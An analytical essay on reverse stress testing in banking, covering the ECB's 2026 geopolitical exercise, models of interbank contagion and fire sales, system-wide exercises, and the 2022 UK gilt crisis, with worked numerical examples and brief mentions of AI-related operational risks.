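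So a firm can apply the resilience approach to wrong answers, but it has to pay for independent checks that it wouldn't need for an outage, and it has to choose what to check. A company that counts stolen payments will not notice if the fraud agent starts to refuse honest customers who have recently moved house. This is a milder form of the sceptics' problem, since somebody has to think of a harm to measure it. The list of harms is much shorter than the list of causes, and customers can add to it by complaining, but a firm can still leave something off.

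### The exercises planned for AI

The Bank of England's test can bring many firms into one scenario, which no firm's private test can do. Systemically important firms take turns to participate voluntarily. In April 2026, the Bank launched that year's round, which concerns an outage at a cloud provider, and it will publish its findings in summer 2027. An industry group also simulated a cloud outage in October 2026.

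The 2027 round will include a scenario about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It will examine how firms and the sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. The Bank also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 for the authorities to practise coordinating their response to several such incidents at once. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of the firms that responded expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. MPA's *Bank of England to stress test AI risk to UK’s financial system* reports that the Bank is also working with other central banks to stress test herding in markets.

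G7 finance ministers are planning something similar across borders. Kommersant's *Страны G7 проведут ИИ-стресс-тесты для банков* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that they met in Bangkok in October 2026 and discussed simulated AI attacks on their countries' largest banks. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, confirmed they had agreed to hold exercises.

The G7 plan is about attacks, and the Bank's 2027 scenario also seems to be mainly about cyber threats. An attack is a sensible place to start, and a joint exercise should reveal whether firms are all counting on the same fallback. Agents that disrupt one another while following their instructions are a different problem. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee acknowledged it in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, writing that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control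 "multi-agent dynamics". To find such failures, participants would have to bring their agents, or realistic copies, and let them interact. If participants only describe what they think their systems would do, the exercise will include only the reactions they already expect.

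## What banks produced when told to search backward

Banks normally send their reverse stress tests to supervisors in private, so outsiders seldom learn whether the tests revealed anything a forward test would have missed. Some banks reported successes to the Basel Committee in 2009, which are encouraging but hard to check. The best public evidence dates from 2026, when the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, had 110 banks run reverse stress tests in the same few months. It then published the combined results.

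In *How do you break a bank?*, the risk consultant van Wiggen (2026) points out that supervisors rarely order reverse tests across a whole sector. A February essay from the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) argues that current stress tests favour "reassurance over discovery", and recommends reverse tests among the remedies. The ECB's exercise is a chance to check how much such tests discover.

### The task the ECB set

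The ECB (2025) announced the exercise on 12 December. Each bank had to identify geopolitical events that could reduce its CET1 ratio by at least 300 basis points. Banks wrote their own scenarios and ran them through their own models. They also filled in a questionnaire about triggers, effects on capital and liquidity, and planned responses, according to Forvis Mazars' *The ECB will reverse stress-test banks on geopolitical risks in 2026*.

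A bank whose ratio falls from 14% to 11% has usually not failed, so this endpoint was gentler than those in the UK and Basel texts. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains the choice. Over the previous 15 to 20 years, the median loss in years when a national banking sector in the EU lost capital was around 225 to 250 basis points. The target was therefore slightly worse than a typical crisis year. It was also a minimum, and about 20% of the banks chose a higher target.

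A bank could meet a target like that with a near repeat of 2009, without imagining anything new. The events that cause a moderate loss may also differ from those that would make the bank fail. If losses grow faster than the shocks that cause them, or if lenders withdraw only once capital falls below some level, a search that stops at 300 basis points can miss the worst of these effects.

The ECB also specified part of the scenario in advance. The cause had to be geopolitical, and banks had to sort its effects into three channels: financial markets, the real economy, and safety and security, which covers physical damage and cyberattacks. Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide support beyond what they had already approved. The FSA had asked for the most likely routes to failure, whereas the ECB asked for the scenario most relevant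 to each bank, even if another was more likely.

To limit the burden on banks, the ECB let the exercise replace the reverse test that each bank would otherwise have submitted in 2026. A bank that did the minimum therefore searched backward only for geopolitical risks.

### Many triggers and a few ways to lose money

Each bank could name up to five triggers. The most common were military conflicts, supply-chain disruptions (including energy), economic sanctions, a loss of economic confidence, political instability and cyberattacks. The conflicts banks mentioned most often were an escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the United States, and tension in the Taiwan Strait.

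The scenarios varied widely, but the losses were much more alike. The ECB could sort the scenarios into four groups by whether they involved a recession or stagflation (a stagnant economy with high inflation) and whether interest rates rose or fell. Most of the damage to capital came from bad loans or lower net interest income, which is what a bank earns on its loans minus what it pays for its funds. Banks with large trading businesses also lost fees and trading income.

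In the typical chain of events that KPMG (2026) describes, energy prices rise sharply, companies go bankrupt and lay people off, and more borrowers default. Many banks reached this chain from different starting points, which isn't surprising, since they used models built for ordinary capital planning. A model that takes in growth, unemployment and interest rates can represent a war over Taiwan and a pipeline explosion only as different values of those variables, so modellers who search with it can distinguish scenarios only by those values.

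In scenarios with cyberattacks, loan losses rose strongly in manufacturing and transport. Several banks had imagined attacks on critical infrastructure outside the bank, which hurt the bank mainly because its borrowers then couldn't repay. A cyber team focused on the bank's own computers and a credit team focused on recessions could each miss this connection. This is the closest the published results come to an unnoticed combination, though they don't show how many banks had already made the connection.

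Some of the work was poor. In a few submissions, loan losses fell during the crisis. In others, the scenario had no clear connection to the loans that geopolitical trouble would hit hardest. The ECB said some banks had taken a "rather rudimentary approach" to turning their scenarios into numbers, and that some were too optimistic about how much their lending would grow in a downturn.

### What an implausible scenario can reveal

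The ECB compared the shocks that banks needed to reach the target with the historical record and found that some banks had to assume much more extreme conditions than others. It said this could be because those banks take little risk or because their models respond too weakly to adverse conditions.

In an invented example, Bank A reaches a loss of 300 basis points when the economy shrinks by 4%, and Bank B reaches the same loss only when it shrinks by 10%. Bank A's model implies a loss of 75 basis points for each percentage point of lost output, and Bank B's implies 30. If Bank B's loans are as risky as Bank A's, Bank B's model understates its losses by more than half.

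A forward test could easily hide this error. Given a 4% fall, Bank B would report a loss of 120 basis points, which would look reassuringly small. In the reverse test, the same faulty model makes Bank B submit a depression as its scenario, and somebody is likely to ask why the scenario has to be so severe. Searching backward can therefore expose a bad model even when it finds no new danger, an advantage that neither supervisors nor sceptics had emphasized.

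An unusual result is easier to spot among 110 submissions, because a 10% fall looks odd when the other banks report 4%. Even then, the ECB would have to look at Bank B's loans to decide which explanation is right. History is also only a rough guide to the chance of a war or a blockade. *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price* argues that only a market could establish what insurance against such losses should cost, and that no such market exists.

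### The lenders who stayed put

Banks had to report how their scenario would affect their liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the cash it would expect to lose over 30 days of stress. Regulators require a ratio of at least 100%. Under the banks' own scenarios, the median ratio fell from 186% to 163% over a year.

If expected outflows stayed the same, that is a loss of about 12% of the bank's liquid assets. Meanwhile, a bank that started with a CET1 ratio of 14% would have lost more than a fifth of that ratio. In a real crisis, at least some big depositors and lenders would probably notice.

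A modest fall may be reasonable, because banks had started well above the minimum and a 300-point loss leaves most of them solvent. The ECB thought that many had handled the connection between losses and funding reasonably, but it found that several had projected no meaningful strain on liquidity. A number of banks showed little or no change in their access to foreign currencies, although others fell below 100% on liquidity measured in a foreign currency. The ECB concluded that many banks' tests generally fail to capture how losses and funding problems worsen each other.

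Several banks wrote scenarios in which the bank took heavy losses but its lenders carried on as before. They did not model how lenders would react, even though everyone at a bank knows that depositors can leave and the ECB had asked directly about liquidity. Banks made the same omission in their forward tests before 2008.

The choice of endpoint probably explains much of this. A bank could stop searching once capital had fallen far enough, and only then had to add the effect on liquidity. If the ECB had started from "all the large depositors have left within a week", no bank could have submitted a scenario in which they stayed. The UK defines failure as the point where counterparties refuse to deal with the firm, so banks there at least have to mention counterparties.

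A July essay from the Systemic Risk Centre (2026) reports that David Aikman and Laura Valderrama want reverse tests to give more attention to such spirals between losses and funding, and to the role of trust. The ECB's results suggest that searching backward will not by itself lead banks to consider these things, so the question they are given has to include the lenders' reaction.

### Cyberattacks, and no entry for AI

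Banks also listed up to five operational problems that could arise in their scenario, such as fraud or a failed supplier. These did not count toward the 300 basis points. Cyberattacks were the most common, listed by 86 of the 110 banks and ranked as the main problem by 57. Disruption at outside suppliers appeared on 44 banks' lists, and problems with clients, products and business practices appeared on 41.

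Several of the 24 banks that didn't list cyberattacks had already covered them by including an attack on infrastructure in their main scenario.

The published categories have no entry for AI. They include internal and external fraud, damage to buildings, "other IT-related risks" and "others", and mostly resemble the headings banks have long used for operational losses. If a bank had worried about AI agents disrupting one another, the ECB might have counted it under IT, suppliers or "others". An attack by hackers using AI would have gone under cyberattacks. So nobody can tell from the results whether the banks thought of AI.

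The categories in the ECB's table matter for what people look for next, because people tend to overlook causes that are missing from a list, as the fault-tree experiment showed. A bank that uses the table as a checklist for its next test will find ten entries, including "others", which accounts for 28 of the 292 mentions. The bank could easily conclude that the named categories cover nearly everything.

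The exercise was also about geopolitics, but a payments company whose fraud agent and repair agent lock each other out can fail without a war or sanctions. A bank with the same problem could have answered all of the ECB's questions correctly without mentioning it.

### What the banks planned to do

The ECB asked each bank how it would respond if its scenario came true. The table lists the responses that at least a fifth of the banks planned, except for a few about staff, sanctions, collateral and problem loans.

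| Planned response | Share of banks | How the ECB classed it |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen computer systems and recovery from cyberattacks | 74% | Largely in the bank's control |
| Monitor more closely and give earlier warnings | 60% | Largely in the bank's control |
| Suspend dividends or cut other distributions | 59% | Internal, but contingent on outside conditions |
| Manage exposures | 57% | Internal, but contingent on outside conditions |
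| Reduce or stop new business | 50% | Internal, but contingent on outside conditions |
| Tighten lending standards | 47% | Internal, but contingent on outside conditions |
| Hedge | 44% | Internal, but contingent on outside conditions |
| Cut costs | 44% | Largely in the bank's control |
| Sell portfolios or other assets | 40% | Dependent on outside conditions |
| Reprice deposits and loans | 39% | Dependent on outside conditions |
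| Change the mix of funding | 35% | Dependent on outside conditions |
| Raise new capital | 22% | Dependent on outside conditions |

Where banks estimated the benefit, these actions would recover a material share of the lost capital. The ECB found most of the actions plausible when it considered each bank alone. It had reservations about banks that expected to sell loans at "ambitious prices" or raise capital in a bad market, and about some that planned to cut payouts without a solid understanding of how investors would react.

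The ECB then warned that the same actions would work less well if many banks took them at once. For instance, banks that were all selling would have trouble finding buyers. The ECB did not estimate how much less the sales would raise.

This warning is the closest the exercise came to uncovering an interaction failure, and the ECB found it by adding up the banks' answers. A bank working alone could not have known that 43 others planned to sell. The FSA had hoped for something similar when it suggested comparing firms' submissions.

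I don't think the backward search deserves much of the credit for revealing this overlap. The overlap became visible because one supervisor had the full set of plans. Supervisors could have asked the same question about responses after a forward test and compiled much the same table. Starting from a loss did force each bank to think about a crisis in which it would need those responses, which may have made the answers more honest.

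The plans also fit badly with the scenarios. Most banks expected to grow more slowly in the crisis but did not assume that they would have to shrink. Yet half of them listed reducing or stopping new business as a response. If they did so, the economy would differ from the one they had modelled.

### Whether anyone foresaw Hormuz

In late February 2026, less than three months after the banks received their instructions, war in Iran led to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. By 19 March the ECB had published its own scenarios for the shock. In one, a loss of 40% of the oil and liquefied gas that normally passes through the strait pushed oil to $119 a barrel. In a worse one, a 60% loss pushed it to $145. The market price touched $119 on 19 March, as investingLive (2026) reported.

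The closure seems to offer a natural test of the banks' foresight. In the published results, about a quarter of the banks named a Middle East conflict, including the closure of the strait, as one of their triggers. In June, *Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026) gave a less favorable assessment. Its headline says that the test "failed to see Strait", and the article reports that some banks had focused mainly on tariffs.

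Neither account means much unless we know when the banks chose their scenarios, because naming the strait was a prediction only if a bank did so before the fighting began. The ECB's results give no submission date. According to KPMG, most banks had chosen their scenarios well before then. But some may still have been working on theirs in March. FIS's *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks*, which cites material from that month, offered banks two outline scenarios for considering "recent and ongoing events".

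"Most cases" could mean as few as 56 of the 110 banks. That would leave 54 that had not decided before the war, and the whole quarter, about 27 banks, could be among them. I doubt that they all were, because Iran had threatened to close the strait many times over several decades, and a bank listing geopolitical dangers in December could easily have included it. Probably a good number of the 27 named it in advance, but we can't tell from the evidence how many.

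The banks that wrote about tariffs may not have made a mistake, either. The ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, and a bank that lends to exporters selling to the United States could reasonably have chosen a trade war. There is also no evidence that the closure cost any particular bank 300 basis points. If it didn't, the banks that left it out still did what the ECB asked.

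Everyone already knew that the strait might close, so naming it meant taking a familiar danger seriously. Supervisors hope reverse tests will encourage this, and the method would deserve some credit if banks did it. But we would learn little from that about whether a backward search can find causes that nobody has thought of.

KPMG makes a better case for the banks. Many had modelled a steep rise in energy prices, whatever the trigger, and the war then caused one. A bank that had modelled an attack on a pipeline was partly prepared for a blockade. This supports the supervisors' argument that preparation can help even when managers get the cause wrong.

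Banks were much less ready for the war's disruption to supplies of helium, urea and synthetic polymers, which many factories and farms need. Few banks had the data to work out how those shortages would spread along supply chains or which borrowers would suffer most. A bank could have named the strait and guessed the oil price correctly without knowing that one of its larger borrowers would run out of helium.

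Finding that borrower would have been useful. The company knew what it bought and shipping firms knew where the goods came from, but that information wasn't in the bank's files, so the bank couldn't have put it together however it searched.

### The case for variety

The ECB defended the exercise by saying that the wide range of scenarios was useful in itself, because each gave its own insight into how trouble could reach a bank. It didn't claim that the banks had predicted the war. In its press release, the ECB (2026) also took the variety as a sign that banks could tailor the test to their own business.

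Many banks searching independently can find a danger that a supervisor would miss. If each of 110 banks has only a 2% chance of thinking of an obscure danger, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 89% (1 − 0.98¹¹⁰). In an ordinary supervisory test, every bank gets the same scenario, so if the supervisor misses a danger, the test omits it for every bank.

The banks were not very independent, though. They read the same news and hire from the same consultancies, and they had the same three channels to fill in. Some of the variety in their scenarios may have come from differences in skill. KPMG found large banks whose good economists had little contact with the risk department, and smaller banks with hardly anyone to do the analysis. An unusual scenario can therefore reflect either a new insight or a bank's misunderstanding of its own loans.

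The banks also had some reason to choose conventional scenarios. The ECB said that weaknesses in their work could affect their capital requirements, though only through its wider judgement of how they are run. A war that raises energy prices is much easier to defend than a strange scenario with little data behind it, which may make a bank look as if it can't model its risks.

Even if one bank found something the others had missed, the others may never hear of it. The ECB published the most common triggers and grouped the rarer ones as "other events". Van Wiggen complains that results in this form make it hard for investors to identify the weaker banks, and original ideas are just as hard to identify. The ECB planned to discuss each bank's results with that bank. To learn from the variety, a bank would need to hear about the other 109 scenarios, especially those that only one bank had thought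 of.

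## What a firm misses when it holds other firms' reactions fixed

A bank that heard about the other 109 scenarios would also want to know how the other banks planned to respond. Without that information it has to make an assumption, and the easiest is that they will carry on as before. This assumption stems partly from the rules. In its guidance, the PRA describes reverse stress testing as a way for a firm to learn where its own business model is vulnerable. A firm that belongs to a UK group must run the test for the group as well as for itself, but the PRA's rule does not require it to consider its rivals.

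A firm also lacks data about its rivals. It knows what it owns, but rivals keep their positions secret, and firms that told one another when they planned to sell might break competition law. Past prices are of limited help because, as the Basel Committee pointed out in 2009, extreme reactions are rare by definition and so carry little weight in models built on historical data. A board is also responsible only for its own firm. It can raise more capital or sell an asset early, but it can't stop a rival from selling bonds.

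Supervisors sometimes hold reactions fixed on purpose. Hałaj, an ECB stress-test specialist, explains in the lecture *Systemic Risk in Finance* that fixed balance sheets make it easier to compare banks. If banks could change theirs freely, one could improve its result by assuming it would sell its worst loans at a good price. But most tests cover one to three years, and real banks would adjust in that time, which could change both the damage and how it spreads.

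### Ten firms and one asset

Suppose ten firms each hold 100 units of the same asset, worth £1 a unit, and each fails if it loses £8. Each firm has a rule to sell 20 units once the price has fallen 3%. Every unit sold lowers the price by a further 0.03 percentage points.

One of the firms runs a reverse stress test and counts only its own sale. Selling 20 units lowers the price by 0.6 points. The firm sells at prices spread evenly over that drop, so it loses an average of 0.3 points, or £0.06, on the 20 units it sells. It loses the full 0.6 points, or £0.48, on the 80 it keeps, so the sale adds £0.54 to its loss. An initial fall of p% therefore costs the firm p + 0.54 in pounds, which reaches £8 when p is 7.46. The board concludes that the price would have to fall by about 7.5% to break the firm.

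Now suppose the price falls by 3% and all ten firms sell. Their sales of 200 units lower the price by another 6 points, leaving it 9% down. Each firm loses £1.20 on the 20 units it sells, at an average of 6% below the starting price, and £7.20 on the 80 units it keeps, which are worth 9% less. Each loses £8.40 in total, and all ten fail after an initial fall less than half as large as the one they thought they could survive.

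Every firm calculated correctly and knew that others could sell. The failure came from a reaction that the firms didn't model. A more careful search by one firm wouldn't find it, because a 3% fall is harmless under that firm's formula.

A firm that did work this out could not save itself by refusing to sell. If the other nine sold, the price would end 8.4% down, and the firm that kept its 100 units would lose £8.40. Its refusal would save the other nine, which would lose £7.86 each. If two firms refused to sell, all ten would survive, but neither could learn that from its own accounts.

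The result also depends on when each firm sells.

| Price fall at which the firms sell | After an initial fall of 3% | Smallest initial fall that breaks any firm |
|---|---|---|
| 3% for all ten | All sell, the price ends 9% down and all ten fail | 3% |
| 3%, 3.5%, 4% and so on up to 7.5% | All sell in turn, the price ends 9% down and eight fail | 3% |
| 3%, 4%, 5% and so on up to 12% | One sells, the price ends 3.6% down and none fails | 5% |
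| 7% for all ten | Nobody sells and none fails | 7% |

Thresholds half a point apart are too close to help, because each sale lowers the price by 0.6 points and triggers the next. A full point is enough to stop the chain after one sale. Different thresholds therefore protect the firms only if the gaps between them are larger than the price drop from each sale. In the second row, only the first two firms to sell survive, because they got the best prices. A firm that understood this would want to sell first, and so would its rivals.

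Firms can look safest when they all share a late threshold. If all ten have a threshold of 7%, they survive any smaller price fall without selling, so a supervisor who watched the price drop by 6% would see no forced sales and no warning. At 7%, they all sell and each loses £12.40.

Firms can have the same threshold without agreeing on one, because they bought the same risk software or have to meet the same regulatory limit. Hałaj lists shared AI models and data as a source of correlated errors and herding. A firm that lets an AI system decide when to sell can test its behavior, but probably doesn't know how many rivals use the same system. In the example, eight sellers at 3% would cause no failures, but ten sellers would cause ten failures.

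### Losses that cause sales, and sales that cause losses

Let p be the initial fall in the price, F the final fall, and S(F) the number of units that all the firms together sell when the price has fallen by F. Then

F = p + 0.03 × S(F).

F appears on both sides because the price fall and the sales depend on each other. A fixed point is a value of F that satisfies the equation. Once the price has fallen by that amount, no firm's rule requires it to sell more. A firm that holds other firms' reactions fixed replaces S(F) with its own 20 units, so it can solve the equation in one step.

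The full equation can have more than one solution. Suppose all ten firms sell once the price has fallen 3%, and the initial fall is 2.7%. If no firm sells, the price stays 2.7% down, which is short of the threshold, and each firm loses £2.70. If all ten sell, the price ends 8.7% down, which is past the threshold, so every firm has still followed its rule. Each loses £8.10 and fails. A brief further dip of 0.3 points would move the firms from the first outcome to the second, even if its cause went away within the hour.

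Bank runs work in much the same way. Having more than one solution also complicates the search. A reverse test of all ten firms should look for the smallest or most likely initial fall that could end in failure. A program that starts from the initial fall and adds sales only as thresholds are crossed will report a fall of 3%. If it also checked for other fixed points, it would report 2.6%.

### Reverse searches that include reactions

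In *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*, Grigat and Caccioli (2017) searched for the smallest outside shock that would make each of 44 European banks lose a given share of its equity. In their model, when a bank loses equity, the loans other banks have made to it lose value in proportion, so those banks lose equity too.

In the simplest version, the banks are identical and each round of losses causes another that is λ times as large. An outside loss of u then grows to u + λu + λ²u and so on, which adds up to u / (1 − λ) when λ is below 1. An outside loss of 5% of the banks' equity is enough to cause a total loss of 10% if λ is 0.5, but 1% is enough if λ is 0.9. If λ is above 1, losses grow with every round, so almost any shock eventually causes a 10% loss.

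Grigat and Caccioli found the same pattern in 2015 data on the 44 banks. As amplification increased, the smallest damaging shock shrank and became concentrated in fewer banks. With strong amplification, they write, shocks to five banks produced roughly 70% of the total losses, but a caption in the same paper gives the figures as ten banks and 50%, so the exact figure is doubtful. They had to estimate who lent to whom from each bank's totals, assuming for simplicity that every bank lends to every other.

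Losses spread between banks in this model, but no bank acts to limit them. For example, a lender writes down its loan to a struggling bank but never demands repayment.

The banks do act in *Reverse stress testing* (Baes and Schaanning, 2023), the fullest attempt to search backward through a fire sale. A fire sale is forced selling that lowers prices and so causes losses for everyone who holds the asset. Düllmann (2019) described the loop when discussing an early draft at a European Banking Authority workshop. A bank loses money on assets it can't easily sell, such as property loans. The loss pushes it over a limit on its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its capital, so it sells bonds to get back under. Those sales lower bond prices, other banks that hold the bonds lose capital, and some of them have to sell too.

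Small losses can force large sales. Suppose a bank's assets are limited to 22 times its capital, and it has assets of £100 billion and capital of £5 billion, a ratio of 20. If it loses £1 billion, it has £99 billion of assets and £4 billion of capital, a ratio of almost 25. To get back to 22, it has to cut its assets to £88 billion, so a loss of £1 billion leads to sales of £11 billion, before counting any drop in the price.

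Baes and Schaanning worked out how each bank could respond to any given shock at the least cost to itself, then used an algorithm to search for the shocks that would spread the most damage even when every bank responded that way. They applied this method to European banks' holdings at the time of the European Banking Authority's 2016 stress test. The 10,000 worst scenarios fell into twelve families, each concentrated in one part of Europe. Scenarios within a family could differ widely but tended to hit the same banks. They concluded that the exact scenario matters less than making sure the most vulnerable banks come under enough stress.

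If that conclusion is right, a supervisor can find the weak banks without predicting the next crisis. But all 10,000 scenarios caused damage through the same loop, which makes it less surprising that the same banks kept turning out to be weak. Different banks might be weak in a run by depositors.

In the 2019 draft, which covered 51 banks, the banks that lost most from the initial shock were generally not the ones that lost most from the fire sale. A bank with sound property loans could stress test its own loan book thoroughly, find nothing alarming and still lose heavily when others sold the bonds it held.

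Düllmann also asked what would change if banks had to meet a limit based on risk-weighted assets instead of a leverage limit. In the draft, banks sold mostly government bonds. This makes sense under a leverage limit, because every pound of assets counts equally and government bonds are usually the easiest to sell. But government bonds often have a risk weight of zero, so selling them to repay debt would not improve a risk-weighted ratio. Banks with that limit would have to sell something else, such as corporate bonds. The modeller's choice of rule therefore strongly affects which market the search will find under stress.

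### Letting banks choose their reactions

*From Stress to Strategy* (Hipp and Ojea-Ferreiro, 2026) gives banks more freedom. It models Canada's six largest banks, which hold over 93% of the country's banking assets. Every quarter, each bank decides how much to add to or cut from each type of asset and funding, weighing the expected return against its distance from the regulatory minimums for capital, leverage and liquidity. The penalty for getting close to a minimum is logarithmic, so each halving of the distance adds the same amount to the penalty, which grows without limit as the distance approaches zero.

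The six banks' combined trades move prices, so each bank's best choice depends on what the others do. The computer searches for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no bank would gain by changing only its own. This is also a fixed point, in both decisions and prices.

Hipp and Ojea-Ferreiro generated 10,000 possible paths for the next two years by reshuffling past quarters. They kept the 280 in which at least two banks came within 50 basis points of their minimum capital ratio. About 65% of these involved a weak economy. In another 23%, house prices were weak while the economy kept growing. In 12% (34 paths), the Canadian dollar and the price of oil rose together.

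They write that conventional scenario design would systematically miss the last two groups. This is hard to accept for house prices, since people have worried about Canadian housing for years. The oil scenario is more interesting. Their explanation is that a strong Canadian dollar hurts companies that earn US dollars, which then struggle to repay their loans while the economy as a whole looks healthy. However, the model doesn't contain this chain of events. Oil prices and exchange rates play no part in the banks' decisions, and the two researchers supplied the explanation after seeing which paths caused trouble. Running the same 10,000 paths with the banks' portfolios held fixed would show how many of the 280 depend on the banks' reactions.

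Hipp and Ojea-Ferreiro also argue that a system of similar banks is fragile. They compare six banks that all have capital ratios of 10.5% with five at 12% and one at 9%, and consider the first system more fragile "even if the average is identical". But the averages are 10.5% and 11.5%, so the second system has more capital. The comparison therefore doesn't support their argument, though the example of the ten firms with one threshold suggests it may still be right.

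In all three models, somebody had to write the possible reactions in beforehand.

| Model | Reactions written in | Reactions left out |
|---|---|---|
| Loans among 44 European banks | Loans to a weakened bank lose value | Any decision to sell, lend less or call in a loan |
| Fire sales by European banks | Banks sell bonds to meet a leverage limit, at the least cost to themselves | Withdrawals by depositors and other lenders |
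| Canada's six largest banks | Banks adjust their assets and funding every quarter | Withdrawals within a quarter, and decisions by individual funds and insurers |

Searching any of these models can reveal a chain of events that nobody had put together, including which bank's sales would bring down which other bank, but not a reaction from the right-hand column. So these methods remove much of the fixed-reaction assumption but do little about mechanisms nobody has thought of.

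*System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report to the G7 by the Banque de France and the Bank of England, warns that the usual formulas for prices in fire sales leave out who buys the assets and assume that some large outside buyer always has the money. They also fit reasonably well only for sales about a tenth the size of what the market can absorb. A reverse search makes this problem worse because it looks for the most damaging fire sales, where the formula is least reliable.

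### What firms wrongly expected of one another

Authorities can avoid some of this guesswork by asking real firms what they would do and comparing the answers. The Bank of England ran such an exercise from June 2023 to November 2024, after pension funds' forced sales of government bonds in 2022 had shown how quickly selling could lead to more selling. French authorities began a similar exercise in October 2025.

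According to Banque de France and the Bank of England, the main finding of the UK exercise was that firms had misjudged one another. They generally overestimated how much new cash they could raise through repos, in which a firm sells bonds and agrees to buy them back. They also overestimated how much clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade, would raise initial margin, the collateral they require in case a trader defaults.

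A fund that expects to borrow more through repo than lenders will provide is making a dangerous mistake, because it has to sell assets when it can't borrow. Overestimating a margin call is fairly safe, since the firm sets aside more cash than it needs. Overestimating repo also makes the firm's own reverse stress test less reliable, an effect that is easy to overlook. A scenario counts in that test only if the firm fails despite its remedies, so a fund that lists "borrow £500 million through repo" as a remedy will wrongly exclude a scenario in which lenders refuse and it fails.

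The Bank of England chose its scenario partly by working backward. It looked for a shock that would force most participants to act, but in which no single price moved further than it had in some past ten-day period. The scenario also included the default of a mid-sized hedge fund, which drove important parts of the banks' responses. The French authorities gave participants no explanation, only ten days of market prices from a shock meant to be a one-in-a-thousand event. If banks react to news as well as prices, a search over prices alone will miss some of their reactions.

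Participants in both exercises thought two rounds were important so that firms could respond again after the authorities had compared their first answers. Each round brings the exercise closer to a fixed point, but two may not be enough. For the ten firms whose thresholds are half a point apart, an initial fall of 3% leads one firm to report a sale in the first round, which takes the price to 3.6% below its starting level. A second firm sells in the next round, and the price ends 4.2% down. The exercise would stop there with every firm looking safe, although six more rounds would take the price 9% down and break eight firms. The authorities could instead ask each firm what it would sell at every price and work out the later rounds themselves. The French exercise does part of this by using a model to estimate the further effects of the sales that firms report.

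The Banque de France and the Bank of England end their report by calling reverse stress testing a particularly powerful way to identify "risks and vulnerabilities that authorities and firms are not yet aware of", but they give no example. The surprises they do describe came from forward tests, which gave firms a shock and compared their responses. These tests exposed the mistaken beliefs about repo because borrowers and lenders were answering the same questions at the same time. A reverse test could do the same only if it also brought them together.

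### The case for testing one firm at a time

The UK's system-wide exercise took about 17 months, and Banque de France and the Bank of England acknowledge that such exercises place a heavy burden on the firms that take part. The exercises may also leave out foreign firms and others outside the authorities' reach, even if they matter a great deal to the market. Authorities can run a model much faster, but a model tends to average out differences between firms, along with some of the overreactions that make a crisis worse.

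A firm can test itself every year with its own staff and data, and it knows details that no outside model contains. Many failures also have nothing to do with other firms' reactions. For example, a lender that has put half its capital into one property developer can find the problem without modeling how other firms would react.

The best defence of these tests is that a supervisor can collect them and look for reactions that would collide, but whether this works depends on what the supervisor compares. If the ten firms submit only their scenarios, all ten will report that they can survive any fall smaller than about 7.5%. This agreement is not strong confirmation, even though the teams worked independently, because they all held the other firms' reactions fixed.

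If the firms also state how much they would sell and at what price, the supervisor can add up the 200 units and find the true figure of 3% in a few minutes. A list of intentions, like the ECB's table of planned responses, can show that many banks would sell at the same time, but not how far prices would fall. A small change to the form firms fill in could therefore provide much of what a system-wide exercise offers, at least for reactions that firms can describe in advance.

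The supervisor would then have to decide what to tell the firms. If they learn that everyone sells at 3%, each has a reason to move its own threshold to 2.5% and sell first. If all ten did this, an initial fall of 2.6% would break them.

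## Whether a backward search could have found the 2022 gilt crisis

In September 2022, a group of British pension investors behaved much like the ten hypothetical firms that all held one asset. They had borrowed heavily to buy UK government bonds, known as gilts. When gilt prices fell, they had to sell, and their sales pushed prices down further until the Bank of England started buying. A one-line calculation could have shown how far yields had to rise to break a fund that had borrowed this way, and the Bank had studied such borrowing four years earlier.

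### How the funds borrowed

A defined benefit pension scheme promises its members a set income, which it may have to pay for decades. The cost of that promise today depends heavily on interest rates. *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (Pinter, 2023) gives the example of a scheme that owes £100, adjusted for inflation, in 40 years. With inflation at 2% and an interest rate of 3%, the scheme needs about £67.60 now. If the rate falls to 2.5%, it needs £82.20.

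Long-dated gilts protect a scheme against this because their prices also rise when rates fall. (A gilt's yield is the return from holding it until it is repaid, so it rises when the price falls.) But many schemes owed more than they owned, and they also wanted shares to help close the gap. A liability-driven investment (LDI) fund lets a scheme hold both by borrowing to buy the gilts.

Suppose some schemes put £100 million into an LDI fund. The fund borrows £200 million through repo, with gilts as collateral, and owns £300 million of gilts, three times its net assets. If gilt prices fall by 10%, the fund loses £30 million and its lenders demand more collateral. Once it has no spare cash or gilts left to post as collateral, it has to sell gilts or ask the schemes for money. Funds can get similar exposure from interest-rate swaps, which also lead to demands for collateral.

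Large schemes usually had their own LDI portfolios, while smaller ones shared pooled funds. In her speech *Risks from leverage*, Bank of England official Breeden (2022) put pooled funds at only 10% to 15% of the market, but these funds had the most trouble raising money quickly.

### September and October 2022

The dates and yields below come mainly from two letters to Parliament by Jon Cunliffe, then the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. One hundred basis points equal one percentage point.

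| Date | Move in long-term gilt yields, in basis points | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Up about 20 | The Bank votes to start selling gilts it had bought in earlier years |
| 23 September | Up 30 | The government announces its tax-cutting "mini-budget", and LDI managers voice their first concerns |
| 26 September | Up about 50 | Managers warn that they may have to sell gilts in large quantities |
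| 27 September | Down 20 in the morning, then up 67 by evening | Managers expect several funds to start winding up the next day |
| 28 September | Down more than 100 | The Bank announces that it will buy long-dated gilts until 14 October |
| 10 October | Up about 30, and about 60 on index-linked gilts | The Bank doubles its daily limit to £10 billion |
| 11 October | Smaller moves | The Bank starts buying index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation |
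| 14 October | Down, then sharply up | The purchases end |

The 30-year gilt yield rose by about 130 basis points between the mini-budget and the morning of 28 September. (Cunliffe also gives 160, perhaps measured from an earlier day or to a peak during trading.) The largest one-day rise since 2000 had been 29 basis points.

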